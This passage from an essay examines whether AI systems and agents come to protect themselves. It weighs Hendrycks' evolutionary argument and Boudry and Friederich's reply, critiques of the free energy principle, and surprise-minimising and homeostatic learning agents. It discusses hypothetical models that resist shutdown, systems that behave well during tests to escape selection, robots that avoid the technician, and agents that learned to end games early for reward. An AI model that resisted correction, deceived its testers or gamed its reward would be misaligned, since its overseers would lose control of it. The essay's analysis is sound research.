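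Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that AI systems are already undergoing natural selection, even though people do the copying. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's 1970 statement of the conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction), which doesn't mention genes or living things. Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet these conditions because they differ from one another, developers build new ones from the code, data and methods of old ones, and companies and armies copy the most successful and abandon the rest.

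Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish systems. Competition pushes companies and governments to hand more decisions to AI and to use the most effective agents. He thinks these will often be the ones that deceive, seek power and have few scruples. Animals sometimes evolve to help one another because they are related or can return favours, but he thinks neither reason would lead advanced AI systems to help humans. Because software copies itself much faster than animals breed, selection could work on it very quickly.

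In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Simon Friederich, a philosopher of science, accept that the development of AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but they argue that these conditions are only minimal and that we can infer little from them about which traits will spread. They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. Typical biological evolution works through small, random changes passed from parent to offspring, whereas AI engineers often make large, deliberate changes. Companies also copy ideas from their competitors, so the family tree of AI systems is badly tangled.

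They think the most important difference is that people with foresight do the selecting. AI development therefore resembles dog breeding more than the evolution of wolves. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too, but breeders have made most breeds gentle by killing dogs that attack people or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using the minimal definition to show that AI systems evolve, then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

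This seems right as a criticism of the argument. An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the selectors. Suppose that models which resist shutdown are slightly better at their work, so that developers base 10 per cent more successors on each of them than on other models. Suppose also that testing catches a share $d$ of the resisters in each generation, and that developers discard these. Resistance spreads only if

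$$1.1 \times (1-d) > 1,$$

so developers can stop it by catching just over 9 per cent of resisters each time. If resisters had twice as many successors as other models, developers would have to catch half.

A self-preserving system that behaves well during tests would escape developers' selection against it. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system must already be selfish to have a motive to hide its selfishness, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair point about origins, although training could produce a little selfishness by accident, as mutation does in animals. Boudry and Friederich add that this selfishness would then have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and that nobody has given a good reason to expect this.

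Competition can also reward safety. Boudry and Friederich note that airlines compete fiercely and that flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they think dangerous. Pan Am went bankrupt after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed failures in its security. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and its makers don't fully understand how it works. But early plant breeders could choose the plants they wanted even though they understood very little about heredity.

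Those breeders also sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. People who select by results can get unintended traits along with the ones they want, and self-preservation is a likely example. Boudry observes that cattle, sheep and pigs still fight for their lives after thousands of years of domestication, and he attributes this to their wild ancestry, which breeding has only partly overwritten. But the instinct is also useful to farmers, who lose money when a sheep walks off a cliff. Similarly, an office will buy more robots of a kind that stays off the stairs, so selection by customers favours some self-preservation. Customers don't want a robot that protects itself against *them*, though, and whether they can have one kind of self-preservation without the other depends on how the robot works. A robot with a specific aversion to stairs would satisfy them, but one that avoids stairs because it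 predicts that a fall would make it deliver less coffee may try to avoid the technician for the same reason.

Boudry and Friederich call an AI system selfish if its own continued existence is among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. They agree with Hendrycks that blind selection could produce such systems. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos has imagined a walled park in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory, and the winners get to copy themselves. Boudry and Friederich would expect that, after enough generations, the robots would resist being switched off. Something similar could happen if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves with variations and without human control.

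Boudry and Friederich think that an AI system that designed its own successors would choose them with foresight, so this would not be blind selection. But foresight doesn't rule out self-preservation, because a system that chose successors for their ability to achieve its goal might well choose ones that were hard to switch off.

### Selection without offspring

Some theorists think reproduction is not essential to natural selection. The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard has proposed that fitness is fundamentally how well a lineage persists, and that leaving many offspring is just one way to persist. One of his examples is the quaking aspen, which can spread for thousands of years by sending up new trunks from a single root system. It is not clear whether a new trunk is an offspring or more of the same tree. Boudry and Friederich treat growth without clear reproduction (as in the rise and fall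 of empires) as a marginal case of natural selection.

The biologist W. Ford Doolittle went further in 2014, arguing that selection can occur among things that neither reproduce nor compete, because traits that help things survive become more common among the survivors. He wanted to know whether this could explain how the Earth's biosphere has stayed fit for life, even though there is only one biosphere and it has no offspring.

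If Doolittle is right, one might expect anything that has been around for a long time to be good at protecting itself. Suppose an office park has 1,000 robots and never replaces any. A hundred of them avoid stairs, and 90 per cent of these survive each year. The other 900 are careless, and only 60 per cent survive each year. After ten years, about 35 cautious robots and 5 careless ones are left, so the share of cautious robots has risen from 10 per cent to about 86 per cent. The animals that fled from predators had the same survival rates, and their share rose by the same amount. But the animals bred, so there could be many more cautious ones at the end than at the start, whereas the number of cautious robots fell by almost two-thirds.

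Through this process, anything else that makes a robot last also becomes more common among the survivors. If another 100 robots sit switched off in cupboards, and 99 per cent of them survive each year, about 90 will be left after ten years. They will far outnumber the cautious ones, though they did nothing to protect themselves. Similarly, the oldest stones on a beach are likely to be the hardest.

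Complex behaviour also cannot easily develop in this way. Doolittle's survivors may change, and a change that helps one of them last will tend to persist too. But suppose that some form of self-protection needs five improvements in a row, and that each attempt at one has a 10 per cent chance of success and is otherwise fatal. Without reproduction, only one thing in 100,000 will get through all five steps. A population of 1,000 animals with the same odds would lose about 900 at the first step, but the 100 survivors could breed back to 1,000 before the next. Reproduction lets a population keep each improvement and replace the members it loses in attempting the next one.

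Survival without reproduction can therefore favour protective behaviour that already exists, but it is much less likely to create it. An AI model that people have copied to thousands of computers may last longer than one stored on a single machine, even if it has never had any information about its own existence.

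## Whether persisting implies protecting oneself

The robots that sat switched off in cupboards outlasted the ones that avoided stairs, so lasting a long time is not in itself evidence of self-protection. The free energy principle seems to link the two more closely, but its mathematics does not establish that whatever persists will stay out of danger. One might expect this because, under the principle, whatever persists behaves as if it were gathering evidence for its own existence, and nothing can gather evidence once it has ceased to exist.

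### What follows from persistence

Friston and colleagues assume that a thing persists, and derive from this that it descends on surprisal. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) proposes a population of software units that nobody instructs to minimise free energy, and predicts that the units that happen to minimise it will persist while the rest cease to exist. The proposal relies on the claim that systems persist if they successfully predict their sensory inputs, which is the converse of Friston's claim and doesn't follow from it. For example, a forecasting program could correctly predict the flood that is about to destroy the building it runs in. If poor predictors in the proposed population did disappear, good ones would remain because of selection, which would depend on how the population worked.

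*Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* (2025) stays closer to Friston. It calls free energy minimisation a physical necessity for any system that persists, and says that systems which fail at it become increasingly surprised until they dissolve. The logic is sound, because if everything that persists minimises free energy, anything that doesn't minimise it doesn't persist. But the wording suggests that surprise causes the damage, and surprisal doesn't measure harm. Someone who starts working nights may spend a lot of time in improbable states without being harmed.

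We also can't use the principle to predict how a thing will respond to a new threat. Suppose two coffee robots have worked in the same building for a year, and the door to the stairwell has always been shut. Only one has a model of stairs. They have made the same trips, so the same probabilities describe them both and every state has the same surprisal for each. If somebody then leaves the door open, only the robot without the model drives through it, and we couldn't have predicted that difference from the probabilities.

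A full description would include the position of the door. But to work out the probability that a robot is on the stairs when the door is open, one must first know what the robot does when the door is open. The probabilities summarise the behaviour, so they can't be used to predict it.

Friston and colleagues largely accept this, since they think the principle becomes testable only once someone adds a model of a particular thing. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) likewise calls it a general description of things, not a falsifiable theory of how they behave. So a prediction that a robot will avoid the stairs comes from the added model, not the principle.

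### Pebbles, crystals and an egg on a spoon

A pebble has a boundary and stays within a narrow range of states, so the free energy principle appears to apply to it as well as to a person. *Between pebbles and organisms* (van Es and Kirchhoff, 2021) calls this the pebble challenge, and its concern is that a principle that applies equally to stones and organisms adds little to biology. A similar problem arises for self-preservation. A pebble does nothing to protect itself, so if the principle describes a pebble, the fact that it also describes an animal can't show that the animal protects itself.

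Friston and Klaas Stephan anticipated the problem in 2007. They replied that a plant exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings and stays far from equilibrium, while a stone is largely at equilibrium. Van Es and Kirchhoff point out that stones exchange energy too, for instance when they give off heat. Distance from equilibrium does distinguish plants from stones, but it doesn't distinguish plants from candle flames, which also burn far from equilibrium.

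Friston and colleagues later answered that living things may be "precise" particles, which are large enough for random fluctuations to average out. Circulation then dominates their motion, which would explain heartbeats and daily rhythms. But planets are also large and have regular cycles, and Friston and colleagues use heavenly bodies as an example of this kind of motion. They also note that the principle applies straightforwardly only to things whose internal states and active states each outnumber their sensory states. A pebble has plenty of internal states, but it is hard to say which of its states would count as active.

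Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, in *Laying down a forking path*, add the example of a crystal that forms in a supersaturated solution. It organises itself, holds together and lasts, but once formed it doesn't keep rebuilding itself as a cell does. They also note that Friston's argument resembles a passage written in 1962 by Ashby, the inventor of the homeostat. Ashby suggested letting any large system with fixed laws run until it settles, then dividing it in two and calling one part "organism" and the other "environment". The organism will turn out to be remarkably good at surviving disturbances from the environment, because the states that couldn't survive them had already disappeared before anyone divided the system.

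Van Es and Kirchhoff give the example of an egg-and-spoon race, in which one can treat the egg as the internal states, the spoon as the sensory states and the runner as the environment. The influences on the egg stay within tight bounds while it is on the spoon. The egg therefore stays in its typical states, but only because the runner is careful. One can't tell from the probabilities of the egg's states alone whether the egg or the runner is protecting it.

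van Es and Kirchhoff's remedy is to require autonomy as well, in the sense that Di Paolo's followers give the word: a closed loop of precarious processes. This does exclude the pebble and the egg. It is an addition to the principle, however, and a system can meet it without acting to protect itself.

### Things that die

So far the argument has allowed Friston his steady state. But anything mortal seems not to have one, or at least not the one he needs. Suppose that a system has a 1 per cent chance of dying at each step. The probability that it is still alive after 500 steps is

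$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066,$$

or about 0.7 per cent. In a steady state, the probability $a$ of being alive would have to be the same after each step as before it, so that $a = 0.99a$, and the only solution is $a = 0$. Death is an absorbing state, and the system's only true steady state is to be dead. Measured against that steady state, being alive is infinitely surprising and being dead is not surprising at all.

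Nobody who defends the principle means this. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) accepts that thermodynamic equilibrium is death for a living creature, and uses "steady state" only for the creature's far-from-equilibrium condition while it is alive. Friston and colleagues require only that the probabilities stay constant over some timescale. Van Es and Kirchhoff say that organisms are not strictly in steady states, and that the term describes their states over a period such as a day.

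Mathematicians have a more exact way to express this idea. A quasi-stationary distribution is one that stays constant among the survivors. If $p_t(x)$ is the probability of being alive and in state $x$ at time $t$, and $P_t$ is the probability of being alive at all, then the ratio

$$\frac{p_t(x)}{P_t}$$

no longer changes, even though both quantities shrink. For example, take 1,000 robots, with 900 in a corridor and 100 on the landing at the top of the stairs. At each step, a robot in the corridor has a 10 per cent chance of moving to the landing. A robot on the landing has an 81 per cent chance of going back, a 9 per cent chance of staying, and a 10 per cent chance of falling. After one step, 891 robots are in the corridor, 99 are on the landing, and 10 lie broken at the bottom. The survivors are still divided 90 to 10, and they will be after every later step, while 1 per cent of them are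 lost each time.

Physicists and epidemiologists routinely use quasi-stationary distributions. *Quasi-stationary distributions for stochastic processes with an absorbing state* points out that, in some models, simulations meant to show stationary behaviour actually show quasi-stationary behaviour, and that not every process with an absorbing state has a quasi-stationary distribution. Ageing might be an obstacle to applying one to people, because the typical states of eighty-year-olds differ from those of twenty-year-olds.

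A quasi-stationary distribution gives mortal things a usable surprisal, but it can also make them look cautious when they aren't. Imagine a clockwork toy that jitters at random from side to side on a table two metres wide. It has no tendency to move in either direction and no means of detecting the edges. If the noise strength $\Gamma$ is 0.004 square metres per second, the toy moves about 9 centimetres in a typical second. Let $x$ be its distance in metres from the middle. The distribution among toys that haven't yet fallen off settles down to

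$$p(x) = \frac{\pi}{4}\cos\frac{\pi x}{2},$$

and about 1 per cent of the remaining toys fall off every second. The strips within 10 centimetres of an edge make up a tenth of the table, but only about 1 per cent of the surviving toys are in them. States near the edge therefore have high surprisal. If we apply the rule from Friston's derivation, that the flow equals minus the noise strength times the slope of surprisal, we find that a toy 10 centimetres from the edge should drift back towards the middle at about 4 centimetres a second. In fact it doesn't drift at all. There are few toys near the edge because toys that go there tend to fall off.

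The rule fails because it assumes that nothing is lost. With losses it needs a correction, which in this example exactly cancels the apparent drift. The correction is negligible for a healthy body in its ordinary states, since the chance of dying in the next hour is tiny. But it grows as the system approaches a fatal state, which is where we want to know whether the system protects itself.

Friston and colleagues offer another way out, which is to give up probabilities of states and work with probabilities of whole paths. Given a starting point, some paths are more probable than others, and this can be true whether or not the system ever settles. In one dimension, if the flow does not vary from place to place, the probability of a path is proportional to $e^{-A}$, where

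$$A = \int \frac{(\dot{x} - f)^2}{4\Gamma}\,dt$$

is the action of the path. The most probable path is the one with the least action, which the system follows when the noise is zero. This version still separates the inside of a thing from its outside, because the two influence each other only through the boundary, and the authors call it slightly more straightforward than the version with a steady state.

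Defining persistence as following a path of least action solves the problem of mortality, but only because it no longer requires the thing to last. If the table is tilted so that the toy drifts towards one edge at 10 centimetres a second, the path of least action runs over the edge. Staying in place for four seconds has an action of 2.5, which makes it only about 8 per cent as probable as drifting. The path of least action can therefore end in destruction, so following it is not a form of self-preservation.

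### Things that change

Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer object to the steady state for a different reason, which would apply even to an immortal organism. A steady state requires the rules by which a system's states follow one another to stay the same, but an organism's rules change over its history. When an infant stops crawling and learns to walk, for example, the relations between its muscles, senses and surroundings change, and the rules change too. The conflict is greatest for adaptivity, the ability to correct course before reaching the boundary of viability. They argue that an adaptive act changes how a system's states develop, because without it those states would have led to death. If so, the acts by which an organism protects itself break the steady state.

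Di Paolo and colleagues consider two replies. In the first, an organism's whole life is a single large steady state, and the organism moves between smaller regimes within it. This works for switching between routines, such as sleeping and eating, but not for learning to drive or permanently giving up a hobby. In the second, each regime is steady while it lasts, and nothing fixes in advance which regimes there will be. This is more plausible, but it leaves the transitions unexplained, and nothing guarantees that an organism minimises free energy during a transition. They don't claim to have ruled out a future version of the free energy principle that could account for such changes.

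Their argument seems too strong for familiar threats. A bacterium that turns away from poison changes direction, but the rule that makes it turn can stay the same throughout its life. Friston and colleagues can also treat slow changes, including learning, as changes in further states of the system. The objection is much stronger for new threats, because including a slow change in the description requires already knowing which quantities can change. Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025), in *What Drives the Brain?*, go further and argue that the possibilities open to an organism cannot be listed beforehand.

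Their main example is the brain on psychedelic drugs, whose activity becomes more disordered, sometimes with lasting benefits. This looks like the opposite of minimising surprise. Friston and the neuroscientist Robin Carhart-Harris acknowledge that it temporarily violates the principle, but suggest that the brain reduces its uncertainty over a longer period by arriving at a better model. They may be right about the drugs, but if a longer timescale can reconcile the principle with either order or disorder, we can't use the principle to predict which will occur, or whether an agent will be cautious or reckless.

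### Whether the boundary is really there

The most technical criticisms concern the Markov blanket, which papers on the principle have defined in two ways. The original definition requires that the inside and outside affect each other only through the blanket. More recent papers require that, once we know the state of the blanket, the inside tells us nothing more about the outside. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, prove that neither definition implies the other. One of their examples is a system of four variables in which the inside and outside don't directly influence each other but are still correlated at about 0.15 when the state of the blanket is known.

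A blanket can carry every influence between inside and outside without keeping a record of them all, much like a letterbox. All the post that enters a house goes through the letterbox, but you can't tell from its present state what arrived this morning. The letter on the kitchen table still matches what the sender remembers writing.

Biehl and colleagues also show that the supposed belief about the outside can be arbitrarily far from the correct one, so the inside need not look as if it has inferred anything. Friston and colleagues replied that some of these observations are correct but that none undermines the principle. They say it applies only where both definitions hold and the blanket arises from sparse influences, and they admit that the early papers didn't make this explicit. They treat a gap between the actual and correct beliefs as a sign of approximate inference. Later versions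 avoid the gap by tying the belief to the most likely internal state for a given blanket. Biehl and colleagues exempt those versions from their proof but point out that this most likely state depends only on the blanket. It is then unclear why the belief belongs to the inside of the thing rather than to its surface.

If the principle applies only where both definitions hold, it may apply to few living things. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined the simplest suitable case, weakly connected systems that obey linear equations. They found that the requirements hold only in "a very narrow space of parameters", where perception and action have a symmetry that is highly unusual in living things. The sun warms a lizard, for example, but the lizard has no comparable effect on the sun. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion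 of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) casts doubt on whether brains qualify, since X-rays and gravity act on neurons directly without going through the senses.

Aguilera and colleagues raise another problem that bears more closely on self-preservation. The derivation describes the average motion of all the systems whose blankets are in a given state, whatever their histories. Suppose half the robots in a doorway are on their way to the kitchen and half are on their way back. Their average velocity is zero, but all of them are moving. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that a population of animals maximises its fitness on average, which tells us little about what one animal will do. A principle about averages could likewise hold for a fleet of robots even if one of them wrecked itself by driving down the stairs.

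Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) defend the principle in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*. They accept that Aguilera and colleagues found a real ambiguity in how earlier papers described the motion of the most likely state, but think these critics misunderstood how surprisal and free energy are related. *One person's modus ponens* (2022), a reply to a different critique, cites work on weaker blankets in large systems with few connections. If approximate blankets are common in such systems, a much wider class of things may qualify than the linear examples suggest.

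Even then, the blanket might be a feature of the model more than of the world, as the philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and three co-authors argued in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). Statisticians originally used Markov blankets to identify which variables in a model they could ignore. Bruineberg and his co-authors argue that the mathematics alone doesn't justify the further step of treating a blanket as the real edge of an organism. Somebody modelling the office could draw one blanket round the coffee robot, another round the robot and its charging dock, and a third round the whole floor, with the lift and the stairwell as its boundary.

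Friston and colleagues have an answer, because they define a boundary by which states influence which others, and that is a fact about the world once one has chosen the variables. Friston also accepts that there are many such boundaries, since he expects to find things inside other things at every scale. But this nesting matters for self-preservation, because the floor may persist while the technician replaces every robot on it. If both the floor and the robot count as things that gather evidence for themselves, the principle doesn't imply that the robot will survive.

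### The limits of luck

A weaker inference from persistence survives these objections. If a thing stays within certain limits for much longer than the disturbances acting on it would allow by chance, something must be counteracting them. Suppose the clockwork toy is still jittering about on the level table after an hour. If it had no way of avoiding the edges, the probability of this would be less than one in a quadrillion, so it is reasonable to conclude that something is keeping it on the table. It is sometimes possible to calculate how strong the counteracting effect is. In the earlier example of body temperature, a noise strength of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25 require an average pull of 0.5 / 0.25 = 2 degrees an hour for each degree away from normal. This reasoning doesn't require a permanent steady state or depend on whether the inside of the thing holds beliefs about the outside.

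The toy might stay on the table because there is a rail round the edge, because a child keeps pushing it back, or because a sensor makes it turn round when it reaches a drop. Only the sensor would give the toy self-preservation in the strict sense, and we can't tell which of the three is responsible from how long the toy stays on the table. To find out, we would have to remove the rail and the child, saw half a metre off the end of the table, and see whether the toy turns round at the new edge.

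## Whether an agent that avoids surprise will avoid its own end

An engineer can test whether an agent protects itself, rather than infer it from how long the agent lasts, because the engineer knows what the agent computes and can change its surroundings to see what it does. Several groups have built agents that try to avoid surprise, or to seek variety, and put them in simulated worlds where they can die. If prediction alone leads to self-preservation, these agents should protect themselves. A well-known puzzle suggests that some of them would not.

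### The dark room

Someone who wanted only to avoid surprise could go into a dark, silent room and stay there. Nothing unexpected would happen, but they would die of thirst within a week or so. Critics of the free energy principle have asked why animals don't generally do this.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the puzzle as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, raises a dilemma about how the agent assigns probabilities to its sensations, which determine how surprising they are. If the agent goes only by how often it has had each raw sensation, it does best in the least stimulating place it can find. If it can interpret its sensations in any way at all, any behaviour is unsurprising under some interpretation, and the theory is true by definition.

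Friston answers that surprise is relative to a model. Suppose a person's model gives a probability of 1 per cent to being in a dark, silent room. Each moment there has a surprisal of 6.6 bits, even though the darkness never changes. If a cave animal's model gives the same situation a probability of 99 per cent, the surprisal is about 0.01 bits. To avoid surprise, the person therefore leaves the room, while the animal stays. Friston admits that this is tautological, since agents that live in dark rooms exist only if they can survive there, and he compares the tautology to the one in natural selection.

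Thornton replies with four imaginary robots that film football matches, all of which minimise surprise. A pink blob appears in the corner of the picture. The first robot moves to get a sharper view of it and crashes into a barrier. The second treats blobs as normal and does nothing. The third expects to see texture, so it leaves and keeps moving until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth infers that there is an elephant on the pitch and flees. Only the fourth appears to preserve itself, and it does so because of what its model contains. Friston thinks that evolution or a designer would select whichever robot had the lowest average free energy. But as Clark points out, someone must first specify the robots' job and the period to average over.

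Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, revived the puzzle in a version that bears more directly on survival. Hunger would not drive the agent out of the room, because hunger in an empty room is easy to predict. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagines lying there and predicting, correctly, "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". An agent that wants only to predict well has no reason to avoid that outcome.

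They add that an agent that falsely predicts that it is drinking water can correct the error by fetching some water or by dropping the prediction, and the second is often easier. Some predictions might be impossible to revise, but people readily stop predicting a drink when they learn that the water is unsafe. Sun and Firestone accept that agents would leave a dark room if they predicted that they don't stay in dark rooms, but they object that one could explain anything this way. One could say that people dance because they predict that they won't stand still, and give to charity because they predict that they will be generous.

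Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that an agent's predictions have to be optimistic. The body keeps predicting adequate blood sugar even in a famine, and the mismatch sends the animal out to look for food. Whether the agent changes the world or changes its mind depends on how much confidence it attaches to the prediction, and some predictions about the body carry high confidence from birth. *Controlled Optimism* says that, given an organism, its surroundings and initial expectations that suit its conditions of survival, everything else follows from minimising error over the long term. That may be so, but the expectation of surviving is then one of those initial expectations.

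Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, object that nobody can tell which predictions are optimistic without knowing what the agent wants. They add that people often predict things they hope to prevent. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may ask friends to keep an eye on them, whereas an agent that fulfilled its predictions would drink too much. Similarly, a patient who expects to die within a year usually still takes the medicine. A theory that replaces desires with predictions therefore has to distinguish between expecting an outcome and aiming at it.

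In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue instead that an agent that minimises surprise over a long period has a reason to learn about the world now so that it can predict better later, and it can't learn much in a dark room. The agent doesn't need to be optimistic, but it does need to be uncertain about what is outside, because an agent that thinks it knows has no reason to go and look. Curiosity would lead the agent out of a room where it would starve, but it isn't reliable protection, because it also led the animal in Kirchhoff and colleagues' example into the river.

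These answers may well explain why animals leave dark rooms, but none of them shows that avoiding surprise is enough to keep an agent alive. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* makes a related point about the word "optimism", noting that an agent whose model specifies dark rooms as characteristic would expect to sit in the dark in the same sense that other agents expect to leave, and nobody would call that optimistic.

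### What the coffee robot expects

Active inference does have a way to separate what an agent forecasts from what it aims at. The agent has one probability distribution for what will happen if it takes a given action, and another, its prior preference, for what it expects to happen to an agent like itself. Expected free energy compares the two. In the form used by Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, the score of an action $a$ over one step is

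$$G(a) = \sum_{s} p(s \mid a)\,\ln\frac{p(s \mid a)}{p(s)} \;+\; \sum_{s} p(s \mid a)\,H[o \mid s].$$

Here $p(s \mid a)$ is the forecast probability that the agent will be in state $s$ after the action, and $p(s)$ is its prior preference for that state. The first sum, called risk, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between forecast and preference, so it is zero only when the two match. The second sum is called ambiguity. $H[o \mid s]$ is the entropy of the observations the agent would make in state $s$, and it is high when those observations would be hard to predict even if the agent knew its state. Lower scores are better. For a longer plan, the agent adds the discounted scores of later steps.

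Suppose the coffee robot's battery is low. If it recharges, it will still be running this afternoon with probability 0.95. If it ignores the battery, the probability is 0.2. The robot can always tell whether it is running, so there is no ambiguity. If its prior preference gives running a probability of 0.99, recharging scores

$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.99} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.01} \approx 0.04,$$

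and ignoring the battery scores

$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.99} + 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.01} \approx 3.19.$$

The robot recharges. The table gives the scores for two other prior preferences.

| Prior preference for running | Recharging | Ignoring the battery | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 3.19 | recharges |
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.19 | runs down |
| 0.01 | 4.18 | 0.43 | runs down |

The forecasts are the same in every row. A robot that expects to be off predicts the results of its actions just as accurately as one that expects to be running, but it uses those predictions to choose an action that will probably leave its battery flat. It is a predictive agent that does nothing to preserve itself. A defender of the free energy principle could say that such a robot wouldn't last, and so wouldn't be the kind of thing the principle describes. That is true, but then we mostly meet robots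 that recharge because the others don't last.

The robot in the middle row has even preferences and does not recharge. To match an even preference, it has to make its future as close to fifty-fifty as it can. Without recharging, its odds of running are 20 to 80, which is closer to even than the 95 to 5 it would get by recharging. The robot recharges only if its prior preference for running is above about 60 per cent.

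Ambiguity can change the result for reasons unrelated to survival. Suppose the robot with even preferences has a faulty sensor that gives clear readings at the charging dock but readings as random as coin tosses everywhere else. Ignoring the battery now has an ambiguity of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, which raises its score from 0.19 to 0.88. The dock's score of 0.49 is now lower, so the robot goes there and gets a full battery, but only because the dock gives clear readings. If the sensor worked only at the bottom of the stairs, the same term would favour going there.

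### Where the expectation comes from

In the riverbank example, natural selection gives the animals their expectation of staying on dry land. Natural selection has the same role in Friston's other work. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* describes aversion to low blood sugar and dehydration as prior beliefs that animals can acquire through natural selection. In the conversation about the dark room, Friston says that evolution equips agents with the beliefs that define what is surprising.

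Kirchhoff and colleagues add that the only self-consistent prior belief is that one's actions will minimise expected free energy. This belief doesn't by itself produce self-preservation, with or without evolution, because every robot in the table minimises expected free energy, including the two that run down. It determines how an agent chooses actions once it has preferences, but not what those preferences are.

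The free energy principle might still explain where the preferences come from if natural selection is a form of Bayesian model selection, as Kirchhoff and colleagues hold. The arithmetic of Bayesian model selection worked for the animals that fled from predators because their survival rates took the place of the probabilities of the data.

Those survival rates were not the animals' own predictions, and animals that predict their own behaviour equally well can survive at different rates. For example, 1,000 animals of one kind might each expect, with probability 0.9, to go into the river, and 900 of them do and drown. Another 1,000 might each expect, with the same probability, to stay on land, and 900 of them do, while the other 100 go into the river and drown. Both kinds have an average surprisal of 0.47 bits about their own behaviour, but only 100 of the first kind survive, compared with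 900 of the second.

Friston would probably answer that we should consider an animal's whole life, since he holds that the longer something keeps its free energy low, the longer it exists. But a longer life also contains more surprises to add up. The land animals have less total surprise only if being dead counts as extremely surprising for both kinds of animal, which assumes the expectation of being alive that we were trying to explain.

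So the Bayesian description includes the evolutionary account without replacing it. Fitness can be called "evidence", but a model gains such evidence by leaving survivors rather than by predicting well. Still, a designer could write 0.99 into the coffee robot in a minute, and an agent might also learn what to expect from experience.

### Agents that learn what is normal

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built agents of this last sort. The name stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. At the start of each episode, the agent has no view about which states are normal. It keeps a record of the states it visits, fits a probability distribution to them, and after each step gets a reward of

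$$r_t = \log p_{t-1}(s_t),$$

where $p_{t-1}$ is the distribution it had fitted before that step. Familiar states therefore earn more than unfamiliar ones. Over many episodes, a standard learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase its total reward. Nobody tells the agent the score of the game or rewards it for staying alive.

On a small version of Tetris, in which falling blocks pile up unless the player completes rows, the agents learned to play almost perfectly and stopped losing. They did as well as agents that Berseth and colleagues had trained to avoid losing. In the shooting game Doom, they learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid that started out sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself and stay at the edge, while agents rewarded for novelty jumped off. In a maze with pursuers, the agents accepted more surprise at first to reach a safe room, but they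 needed an extra reward for exploring to find it.

These results look like good evidence that avoiding surprise leads to self-preservation, because the agents had no ancestors and got their expectations from their own experience. But Berseth and colleagues chose worlds in which things go wrong unless the agent acts. They say that in a static world the agent may find a trivial way to avoid surprise, as in the dark room problem. They could also change what the agent did by changing what it expected. When they gave the Tetris agent an initial record of boards in a checkerboard pattern, it arranged its blocks in a rough checkerboard.

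A more damaging detail, in the paper's appendix, is that some of the agents learned to end the game as soon as possible. In Doom, dying quickly returned them to a familiar starting position, and Berseth and colleagues had to make the player invulnerable to stop them. In Tetris, the agents piled all the blocks into one tower, which lost the game quickly without making much of a mess. The researchers changed the rules so that losing cleared the board and the episode continued.

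An agent of this kind also has an arithmetical reason to prefer a short life. Its reward is the log of a probability, so in a game like Tetris, with a finite number of possible boards, the reward is never above zero. If the agent gives each board it sees a probability of 1/2, its reward is about -0.69 per step. The total is about -347 for an episode of 500 steps and about -7 for one that ends after 10. If nothing counts after death, the agent minimizes its total surprise by dying early.

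Fixing the episode length removes this incentive, because the agent then has to observe whatever follows its "death", and a sudden change to the board is surprising. Berseth and colleagues' humanoids also fell less often on the cliff, and on a narrow pedestal, when episodes had a fixed length. But real death is more like the version the researchers had to change, where the episode ends when the agent dies. A robot destroyed by falling down the stairs makes no further observations that could surprise it.

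### Keeping the battery at 80 per cent

Another way to build the agent is to base its reward on its body's needs. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) define primary rewards as outcomes that meet physiological needs, and prove that seeking these rewards is equivalent to keeping the body stable.

A simple case shows why. Let $D_t$ be how far the coffee robot's battery is from a set point of 80 per cent at step $t$, and let the reward be the reduction in that distance, $D_t - D_{t+1}$. Charging from 50 to 70 per cent earns 20, and charging from 80 to 100 per cent loses 20. The discounted total is then

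$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D_{t+1}.$$

The robot can't change its starting distance, $D_0$. To maximize the total, it has to keep all the later distances small, which means keeping its battery near 80 per cent.

An agent like this usually looks after itself, because a body that stays near its set points is usually alive. It also has a reason to plan ahead, since a robot that predicts a busy afternoon can charge in the morning. But the reward depends only on the variables in the formula, so it protects the robot only as far as the robot's survival affects them. If a fall down the stairs destroys the robot when its battery is at exactly 80 per cent, and nothing after the fall is scored, the robot scores as well as if it had kept the battery at 80 per cent for ever. Its designers could add the state of its frame to the formula,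 but only if they foresaw the need.

In animals, the set points come from natural selection. The theory explains how an animal can learn to maintain the temperature or blood sugar level it needs, but not why its set points are ones at which it can live.

### Agents that seek variety

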